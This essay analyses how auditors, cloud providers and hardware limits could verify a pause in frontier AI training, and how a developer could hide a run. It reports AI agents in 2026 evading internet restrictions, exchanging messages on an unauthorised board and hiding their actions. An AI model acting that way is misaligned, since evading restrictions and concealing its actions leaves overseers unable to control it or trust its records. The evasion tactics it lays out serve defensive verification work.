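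Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, and a published refusal would be informative. But if an engineer told Apollo that a secret training run was under way, Apollo could not publish this without OpenAI's attestation or other evidence, and its access to such evidence also depends on OpenAI.

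### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face better shows what outsiders can do with a company's internal records. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's records of the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

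METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also studied the agents' apparent motives and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

However, three people could not read that much material in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to their own AI agents. The three acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and were much less reliable. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

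An auditor checking a pause would have an easier task in one respect, because records of which chips did what are mostly numbers that ordinary software can add up without interpreting anyone's motives. But the investigators already knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, while an auditor confirming a pause has to show that frontier training did not happen. Records chosen by the company would do very little to show that.

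### Confirming a pause from a company's records

Suppose company C from the earlier example has promised not to run any training job above a certain size for three months. The auditor first asks C to list its data centres, its cloud accounts, the runs it has stopped and the work it intends to continue, so that the auditor has specific claims to try to disprove.

The most useful record is probably the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. It normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. The auditor would look for jobs that used many chips for a long time, and for groups of smaller jobs that might be parts of one run. C could delete entries, label training as something else or leave a whole cluster out of the log. The auditor can expose a crude deletion by checking whether logged and idle hours add up to the cluster's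 total. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the logged jobs account for 60 million and idle time for another 4 million, 8 million are missing. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, that is enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2% of the frontier run in that example. The gap might be a bookkeeping error, and it is far too small to hide the whole run.

C can avoid a gap by mislabelling the jobs, so the auditor next compares the log with the cluster's utilisation, which shows how hard the chips were working. A large pre-training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy in step for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. If C doctors its own readings, they may not match the electricity supplier's bills. Reinforcement learning is harder to catch this way because much of it is inference, with a model attempting tasks. If C passes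 it off as customer traffic, the auditor can compare that traffic with what customers paid for. But C's staff and internal AI agents also use its models, and this use produces no customer bills. Checks on the chips themselves could help to distinguish such internal use from reinforcement learning.

The auditor can also use checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, as evidence. When the pause begins, the auditor records the hash of the latest checkpoint, and when training resumes, C has to start from weights with the same hash. This proves that C kept the old checkpoint, but C could have copied it, continued training the copy elsewhere and switched to it later. The auditor would therefore look for unexplained files of the right size in C's storage systems and for large transfers to other sites. The auditor could also require C to keep the checkpoints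 and data from the resumed run, then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next.

The company's compute budget would show where the chips from the stopped run went. If the company has really stopped a large run, many chips will be idle or reassigned, and managers will have argued about who gets them. A company that was still running it could hide it in the budget under a heading such as safety research or customer service, so the auditor would ask the supposed recipients what they did with the chips and compare the budget with the accounts, the scheduler log and invoices from cloud providers.

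Changes to the company's code can reveal preparations for a run as well as the run itself. Most software teams keep a history of these changes, and the auditor can require every large job to record the version of the code it used. If C keeps a private copy of its training code, some jobs will have used a version missing from the official history. But the auditor also has to judge what the visible code is for, and there may be too much of it to read. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, an auditor there would almost certainly need AI to help review it, and that help would have the weaknesses Greenblatt described.

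Staff interviews can help connect these records. A large training run needs people to watch it and fix failures, so the auditor could ask engineers separately what they worked on last month and who was on call at night. C could offer only well-prepared employees or have a manager sit in, so the auditor should choose whom to interview, perhaps at random from the payroll and on-call lists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims. An engineer may be the only person who knows that a cluster reported as idle since March has been in use.

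These checks make cheating harder because C has to keep several sets of records consistent and more people quiet. But C supplies most of the evidence, and none of these checks would reliably expose a data centre that C had left off its list. C's models, as well as its managers, might falsify the records. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done during the summer's attacks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as critical to security. An auditor would want copies of the logs stored where neither C's managers nor its models could alter them.

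METR's team at Anthropic may be fairly close to having the access needed to verify a pause. The ban on seeing model architecture matters little, since an auditor needs to know a run's size and dates, not the model's design. At OpenAI, METR will study one reinforcement-learning run in depth, but it would not learn from this whether OpenAI was running another.

### The pauses of August, September and November 2026

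OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 without an agreement between them, and outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' announcements.

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning for models it intended to deploy, but not pre-training, research runs not meant for deployment, or inference for customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). An auditor would have had to decide which runs were "deployment-focused", which depends on what OpenAI meant to do with the result. The hold on the largest run would have been much easier to check.

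The September pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The press took this to mean that all training of the latest models had stopped, though OpenAI may have meant only training and evaluation with tool use. On either reading, work on less capable models could continue, as could inference without tools. To verify the pause, an auditor would need to know which model each job was running and whether that model could use tools, neither of which can be determined by counting busy chips. OpenAI would itself decide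 when to resume training, which it said it would do once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks and tools on which a model trains) for several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments or pre-training. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after publishing the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

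No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed any of these pauses. METR and Redwood had people at OpenAI during the summer, but they were there to study the attack. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week test, run with Redwood, of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, but no check of a pause. There is no particular reason to think either company lied, since both had just suffered embarrassing security failures and had good reasons of their own to stop. But a rival deciding whether to stop its own training would have had only their word to rely on.

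Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run, disclosed in November, is a better opportunity. It concerns one large run, which is relatively easy to define, and METR's team was already on site. METR could state that the run had not begun by a certain date, which would reveal little of commercial value beyond what the prospectus had already disclosed. METR does not seem to have done so. Asking it for such a statement would be an easy first step if Anthropic wants rivals to take its conditional promise seriously.

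### Research that continues after training stops

Even after a confirmed halt to large training runs, developers could still look for better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and he based his framework on a draft treaty he wrote with several colleagues. He did not try to decide which research a treaty should ban.

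The main difficulty is that experiments can be small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, for about half of these innovations. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would perform that computation in less than four days. The 8 million missing chip-hours in the example above would be too few for a frontier run but enough for more than 10,000 such experiments. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

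The problem is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which are worth using. Few people can do this work (Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate), so inspectors could in principle concentrate on them. He also guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

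Scher lists 28 mechanisms, five of which he regards as supporting measures rather than verification in the usual sense. He groups them by target (secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods) and ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits. For secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, then two kinds of intelligence gathering, then interviews. For declared organisations, he ranks AI-assisted code review first and resident auditors second. There is a precedent for resident auditors in the full-time inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978.

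Scher acknowledges that many of the methods are unreliable. Companies could keep records and hand them over on request, which would be easier than admitting auditors but provide weaker evidence. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that no banned research was taking place, but a highly competent cheat would get around this. Testing models for unexplained improvements could only give inspectors a reason to look further, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. He would use polygraphs despite their poor scientific standing, but only as an additional reason to investigate.

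Scher's preference for automated code review deserves some caution. The system would search code, experiment logs and documents for banned research and pass only the relevant findings to human inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Scher recognises that inspectors would have to ensure that it reviewed all the right code and that nobody could trick it or turn it against them. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their own AI agents suggests that the system may also judge poorly even when nobody is trying to trick it. A reviewer would have to tell a new training algorithm from a routine change, and human experts would often disagree about that.

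Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. As those systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer human experts and so have fewer people who might talk, which weakens the method he ranks first. He is uncertain how easy verification would be overall, and his rankings are informed opinions that nobody has tested against a real attempt to cheat.

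Most of these methods assume a treaty between governments, backed by criminal penalties and intelligence services. Companies in a voluntary pause could adopt resident auditors, record-keeping, signed statements and interviews, but would have no power to search a rival's offices. They could also require large runs to use only training methods known before the pause, and have the auditor review the code before training resumed. Scher proposes something similar for large monitored clusters. These measures would reduce what anyone could gain from secret discoveries, but would not prevent such discoveries.

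### Whistleblowers and the fired OpenAI researchers

Interviews and whistleblowing are attractive partly because they require no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates both as highly feasible within a year. Interviews also have a precedent in arms control, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. In the draft treaty that Scher used, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), American and Chinese interviewers would question researchers, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own government. The observer is meant to prevent misconduct, but a researcher whose government ran a secret project would be unlikely to speak freely with the observer present.

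An employee of a private company has a similar problem. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and he had been its main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

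Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dispute probably makes employees more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. Employees now know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and they may not know exactly what they are allowed to share. A pause agreement could reduce this reluctance by stating in advance what any employee may tell the auditor, and by making it a breach to punish anyone for sharing that information.

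Paying whistleblowers could also help. Scher's model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The parties to a private agreement could fund rewards from the penalties collected under it. The rewards would have to be large, because an engineer at a frontier developer may own shares worth millions that would gain value if the secret run succeeded.

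Existing law only partly protects people who report a secret training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to address the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the Act, to the authorities. An engineer outside the safety teams might not qualify. The Act also might not cover a report of a secret training run, because breaking a promise to competitors is not necessarily a danger of that kind or a violation of the Act.

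### What the law requires of auditors

Embedded evaluators have little legal backing. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI presented its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access, and worried that the weaker standard had replaced it.

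Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits of frontier developers, while California's scheme is a registry of auditors. A legal duty to undergo an audit would answer part of SE Gyges's objection, because a company could not end the arrangement at will. A registry helps identify auditors who are qualified and independent enough to do the work, but registration alone does not give an auditor access to a data centre.

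Neither state measure appears to require an auditor to check a pause, and the accord does not either. Auditors check whether a company is following a rule or keeping a promise, and none of the three obliges a developer to stop training. A company could partly fill this gap by writing a pause into the safety framework that California's 2025 Act requires large developers to publish. The Act forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, so a company that secretly kept training while claiming to comply could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

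## Using cloud providers' records to detect large training runs

An auditor inside company C relies mostly on records that C supplies. If C rents its chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the provider has its own records, which C cannot edit. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering. The same records could help C's rivals check whether it is keeping to a pause.

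### What a provider can see

Cloud providers normally promise not to look at a customer's code or data, but they can estimate how much computing the customer has done without looking at them. They already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from. For billing, they record which chips a customer rented and for how long. They also monitor power draw and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and they meter the data that enters and leaves. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already used such measurements to improve their services.

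A cloud provider can calculate a rough upper limit on a customer's training compute from the chip-hours it billed and an assumed utilisation rate. The customer would struggle to falsify the chip-hours, because the provider allocates the chips. But the total covers everything the customer ran, which could be one large training run, fifty small ones or only inference. The network layout narrows the possibilities somewhat, because chips without a fast connection between them are poorly suited to working on the same run. The provider has to examine the chips' activity to narrow them further.

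### Training, serving customers and reinforcement learning

A provider can look at network traffic, as well as how steady the load is, to tell pre-training from serving customers. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to show regular traffic among its chips and little to the internet, whereas a company serving customers receives requests from the internet all day. The two also draw power differently. In pre-training, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power data and detected this pattern in at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide.

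Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since much of it is inference. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such run on a cluster of Nvidia H200 chips. A small group of machines updated the model's weights and, after each update, sent them to a larger group that generated the model's attempts. A provider that counted only the small group as training would miss most of the machines in the run.

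Machines that serve customers receive requests unpredictably, whereas those that generate attempts for reinforcement learning receive tasks in batches from the training software, which decides the tasks' order and often the number of attempts at each, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). A cloud provider might therefore notice bursts of work that match no incoming requests, or repeated transfers of a full set of model weights.

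A developer could blur these signs without intending to cheat. *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating training attempts on spare chips in the clusters that serve customers, which may be in a different data centre from the rest of the run. Customer traffic and training attempts would then share the same machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and serving customers may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Provider records would so have been a weak check on OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August.

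### Splitting a run to stay under a limit

Structuring means splitting a large cash deposit into several small ones, each below the amount that a bank must report, to hide it from the authorities. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines the equivalent for training runs. Fist also helped propose using cloud providers as intermediaries.

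A developer could try to hide a large training run in several ways. It could start training with one provider, then move the partly trained weights to another account or provider and continue there. It could train at several sites at once and have them exchange updates. Or it could disguise the run, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looked like running a model for customers.

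Seferis and Fist's detection method begins with single jobs. The provider compares each job's total FLOP, its FLOP per second and the speed of the connections between its machines with three thresholds. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds, and as potentially training if it exceeds any of them. It also accepts a customer's declaration that a job is training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of about 10^24 FLOP for a single job, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which American developers once had to report a run, because a large run could be split into many smaller jobs.

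The next stage adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Inspectors look into the customer if the combined total exceeds the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier model in less than three or four years. Seferis and Fist chose that period because a developer that took so long would fall far behind its rivals.

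Seferis and Fist base the method on the assumptions that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are and take the measurements the method needs, and that developers want to finish a run within about 18 months. They also assume that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, but they acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle to it is political.

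Seferis and Fist argue that each kind of cheating would fail, but they did not test the method on real or simulated workloads. Splitting a run into successive jobs does not lower the customer's rate of computation. Adding other activity to disguise a run does not remove the computation that training needs. Sites that train together have to exchange updates, and at frontier scale that traffic would be conspicuous.

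The argument about disguise is correct, but it does not help a provider distinguish training from other heavy use. A popular chatbot running on 50,000 well-connected chips would also exceed all three thresholds. The method therefore identifies customers who could be training a large model, and inspectors must find out which of them are. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer unnecessary inspections to missed runs.

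Seferis and Fist were less sure about detecting training spread across several sites. Researchers had already cut the traffic it requires about 500-fold, though only for small models on four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist thought that a frontier run would still produce a visible flow of data after a thousandfold cut, and that the flow's regular timing would help to identify it. They conceded that looking for this traffic fails if parts of a model can train almost independently, for instance as separate "experts" that the developer joins at the end.

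### One run at four providers

Suppose A, B and C have agreed not to train any model with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. C wants to secretly do the run from the earlier example, which needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 100,000 H100s for 145 days. C divides the work equally among four cloud providers.

If C uses the four providers in turn, each rents it 100,000 chips for about 36 days. Each bill is for 87 million chip-hours, or 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This is below the limit, so a provider that checks only its own total has nothing to report. A body that receives all four sets of records can see that one customer used the same number of chips for 145 days without a break, and that the combined total is two and a half times the limit. It can also see a very large file leaving one provider just before the rental at the next begins.

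If C uses all four at once, each provider sees 25,000 chips in use for the full 145 days, which is again 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. C must also keep the four sites synchronized. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, and every site sends out a full set of updates once an hour, that is 2 terabytes an hour per site, or about 7 petabytes over the run. One provider might mistake this traffic for a backup, but the combined records would show four sites sending and receiving similar amounts at the same times, which is much harder to explain innocently.

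The speed test would catch C sooner. To prevent anyone from reaching the limit in under three years, it would have to flag any customer computing faster than about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the speed of roughly 5,300 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each of the four providers would see C far above that threshold. But the test would also flag every other customer with 5,300 busy chips, even one that rented them for an hour. C could also try to stay below the threshold by spreading the run over 19 or more providers. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host a whole frontier run, but many more can probably rent out 5,000 chips, so the smaller ones would have to report as well.

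A lower limit makes splitting a run harder. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, each quarter of C's run would exceed it, and C would need at least six providers. Heim and colleagues expected a developer to need more than ten, because they assumed that the limit would be just above existing models and that the next generation would need about ten times as much compute. C would need fewer if it wanted only a modest improvement.

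All this assumes that the central body knows the four customers are the same company. If C rented through four subsidiaries under different names, adding up each customer's jobs would give four totals below the limit. The providers would therefore need to check each customer's identity, which banks call "know your customer", and find out who ultimately owns it. Very few customers can afford 25,000 chips, so providers could investigate each of these customers thoroughly. Heim and colleagues point to the enhanced checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the real owners. Seferis and Fist would protect privacy by replacing customers' names with codes, which would work only if all the providers used the same code for the same owner.

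### How accurately software can classify a job

Better classification would reduce the number of unnecessary inspections. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how well software can distinguish training from other workloads using telemetry, the readings a chip gives of its own condition. They recorded nine readings once a second, all of which Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier, which correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second periods they gave it.

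That is impressive, but the classifier also mistook about 3% of the periods without training for training. A customer-service job that runs all day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so it would set off nearly 90 false alarms. A provider would have to wait for a persistent pattern before reporting anyone. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy on a related task, and Heim and colleagues thought that a 5% error rate might still be too high for deciding whom to report to a regulator.

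Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it identified that disguise every time. Against disguises it had not seen, it was right 95.2% of the time on average if the evader had no access to earlier versions of the classifier, and 43% to 87% of the time if the evader did. One evader with such access ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training job and switched to other work whenever the copy rated the job too suspicious. Providers would therefore need to keep their classifiers secret and update them often.

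In tests on a desktop computer, several disguises also made the CPU work so hard that the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the AI chip's reported power, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for undisguised AI and scientific work. A cloud provider that meters the electricity for its racks might notice the difference.

These tests differ greatly from a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in a single machine and included no reinforcement learning. They also assumed that nobody could falsify the readings. This is reasonable when the provider controls the machine and the customer controls only its own software, but not when a developer owns the machine.

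A proposal for open telemetry, also from 2026, would allow larger tests. Publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from their machines with a description of each job. The first could be Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that was used to train an open model called Apertus. Frontier developers would probably not publish the descriptions, and individual researchers don't have enough chips.

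The resulting data would help build classifiers, and the centres could start soon because the chips already produce the readings. The data would not verify a pause, because the volunteers would be the organisations that worry people least. A frontier developer might even join and then argue that it had done enough.

### What the law requires of providers

The law requires few of the reports that this kind of detection needs. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required companies to report the location of any cluster with fast enough connections between its machines and a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, about that of 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

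The Commerce Department had meanwhile drafted a rule for cloud providers, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which contains a customer identification programme and a section on reporting the training of large AI models. A proposed rule is not binding until the department issues it in final form, and the status of this one is unclear. Because it was aimed at foreign customers, it would not have made a provider report an American company that was breaking a pause, even if it had been in force.

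Export controls give providers and their suppliers a different reason to ask what customers are training. Under the Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance, a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* adds that training for a customer based in China or certain other countries is a warning sign that a supplier has to investigate. The guidance concerns who the customer is and what the model is for, and does not require anyone to report the size of a training run.

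Other laws place the duty on the developer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A cloud provider's records could help check such a notice.

To some extent, companies in a voluntary pause could manage without a new law. C could instruct its cloud providers to give the auditor its bills, network records and telemetry, which would remove most objections about confidentiality. C might omit one of its providers, so the agreement could have C authorise every large provider in advance to tell the auditor whether C or any company it owns is a customer. Providers might face antitrust questions themselves if they compared customers' records directly with one another, so it would be safer for each to report separately to the auditor.

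### Developers with their own data centres, and providers with a stake

The greatest weakness of provider records is that some of the most important training runs never involve an outside provider. Google and xAI, among others, train models in their own data centres, so any billing records are kept by the company being checked. Heim and colleagues suggest closer regulation, whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such companies, and compare the problem to that of a corporation that owns a bank. A pause that relied on cloud records would also be uneven, because a company that rents its clusters would be open to checks that a rival with its own data centres would escape. The company that rents could reasonably refuse to sign on those terms.

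Even an outside provider may not be neutral. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, which the US Federal Trade Commission had begun to examine that January. A provider that owns part of a developer gains if the developer's next model succeeds, and it also earns rent on every chip in the run. Both interests give it a reason to accept a poor explanation from the developer, or to report training as computing used to serve customers.

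A provider that competes with its customer might have the opposite bias. Google sells cloud computing and also builds frontier models, so it could see when a rival using its chips was training and roughly how large the run was. During a pause, it might be quick to accuse that rival, especially if a dispute would release everyone from the agreement. The auditor should therefore ask for the underlying records whether the provider reports a breach or says there was none.

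Heim and colleagues propose that governments regulate the providers too, with spot checks, possibly licences, and a register of who has bought advanced chips. The register would be particularly useful against a provider that protected its customer, because it would show how many chips the provider had bought. If the provider had bought 300,000 chips but accounted for only 200,000 in its reports, the auditor would know to ask about the other 100,000.

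## Checking that chips in known data centres are not training a large model

An auditor can use a chip register to find out how many chips a company has, but not how the company uses them. Suppose C owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s and says they are only running inference for its customers, which a pause on training would allow. C would make this claim every day about most of its chips, so the auditor needs a routine way to check it.

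The usual approach goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale Neural Network Training via Compute Monitoring*. Shavit proposed that operators keep a full record of each training run, which a verifier could test by repeating small parts of the run. The chips would also log some values that the record had to match. Two longer reports have since covered the details. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, draws on 18 expert interviews. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. Both reports are about governments checking each other, though many of the methods would also work between companies.

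C can show that chips are not part of a large training run with evidence either that they can't take part or that they are doing other work. Scher and Thiergart propose adding up both kinds of evidence, which is known as compute accounting. C passes if the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. If C's evidence covers 95% of the 72 million chip-hours that its data centre has in 30 days, 3.6 million are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the frontier run in the earlier example. If the same share goes unexplained every month, C could do about an eighth of the run in a year.

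### Counting and inspecting the chips

C first gives the auditor a list of its chips, with serial numbers and locations. Inspectors visit the building, count the chips and check their serial numbers against the list. They then have to make sure the list stays accurate. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras pointed at the chips and joint monitoring of every entrance through which equipment can pass, as the START nuclear arms treaty provided for at some sites. Baker and colleagues add a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of a nuclear plant for hidden rooms, sometimes during construction.

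An accurate chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done, but doesn't show what C used the chips for. C might defeat the count by leaving a dead chip in the rack and moving the working one elsewhere, so inspectors would need to switch on a random sample to check that the chips work. They would learn how many chips C has and of what type, which C may want to keep secret, but nothing about its models. C could prove a complete halt by unplugging the data centre and letting inspectors check the backup generators, but it would then have to stop serving customers from that site too.

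### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

In a large training run, each group of chips usually works on its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, which are the adjustments to the model's parameters calculated from that data. A group that serves customers only has to receive questions and send answers. Scher and Thiergart would therefore divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without needing to see any code.

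Scher and Thiergart worked out a possible limit for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter. In Meta's run a pod processed 131,072 tokens per batch, with each chip achieving about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

time per batch = (131,072 × 6 × 405 billion) / (128 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.2 seconds

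In that time the pod must send 405 billion gradients of two bytes each and receive as many back, which is about 810 gigabytes each way, or 131 gigabytes per second. When the same pod serves customers, it reads about 40,000 tokens per second at no more than 17 bits each, or 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

A cheater could narrow this gap by sending less data. Researchers have trained small models with groups of chips that exchange updates only once every 100 steps or more, and others have compressed gradients about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assumed that the two reductions would multiply, which lowers the required bandwidth to about 13 megabytes per second. They then set the limit at 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit), which is enough for text inference but only about a hundredth of what even this kind of training needs.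 They called the figure an illustration, since a real limit would depend on methods that companies keep secret.

They also considered a run in which each pod holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. This needs far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients for the whole model. But even with a model designed for the purpose and a further hundredfold reduction in bandwidth, the pods would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

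Loading the full Llama model into a pod at the permitted speed would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let a switch open the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. C could use these openings to exchange gradients between pods, but each pod would take about 28,000 training steps from one opening to the next. The experiments they cite tested gaps of at most 500 steps between exchanges, and at 500 steps a model with 1.1 billion parameters already performed worse.

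Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. A pod can generate attempts at tasks and send them out as text, which takes no more bandwidth than answering customers. C would have to wait for the next opening to load updated weights, so the attempts would come from a model up to two days old. That would probably make the training less efficient, but it is a much smaller obstacle than pre-training faces. A pod could also run experiments on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s need about five and a half hours for 10^21 FLOP, which was enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

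C could also connect the pods secretly. A 5G phone can transmit about 500 megabits per second, 500 times the limit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The limits could also prevent models from producing images and video, which would inconvenience honest companies too.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments with AI chips showing that bandwidth limits separate training from inference. It also reports that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits traffic at the level of a server tray. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design for a model much larger than Llama, with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. Each pod is a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, and a router assigns customers' requests to pods at random. The design comes from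 the company's own blog, and the economics of serving such a large model under a bandwidth limit are still uncertain.

Chips that can only run inference would be a more permanent solution. Companies such as Groq already sell specialised inference chips, but MIRI's *Summary* of its report warns that a determined state might still train on them. Manufacturers would have to design chips specifically to be bad at training, and replacing existing chips would take years.

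### Recording what passes through the network

The auditor could also record traffic instead of limiting it. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps store only hashes of the traffic, while C keeps the traffic itself. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which C must send to a secure facility for checking.

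Taps at the edge prove what data entered and left the building. C could still train a model inside, but it could not send the weights out by cable without leaving a record. Cankaya and colleagues say their design prevents the results of covert work from being removed, but does not directly prevent the work itself. C might also hide information in ordinary-looking customer requests, or use the secret model without moving it.

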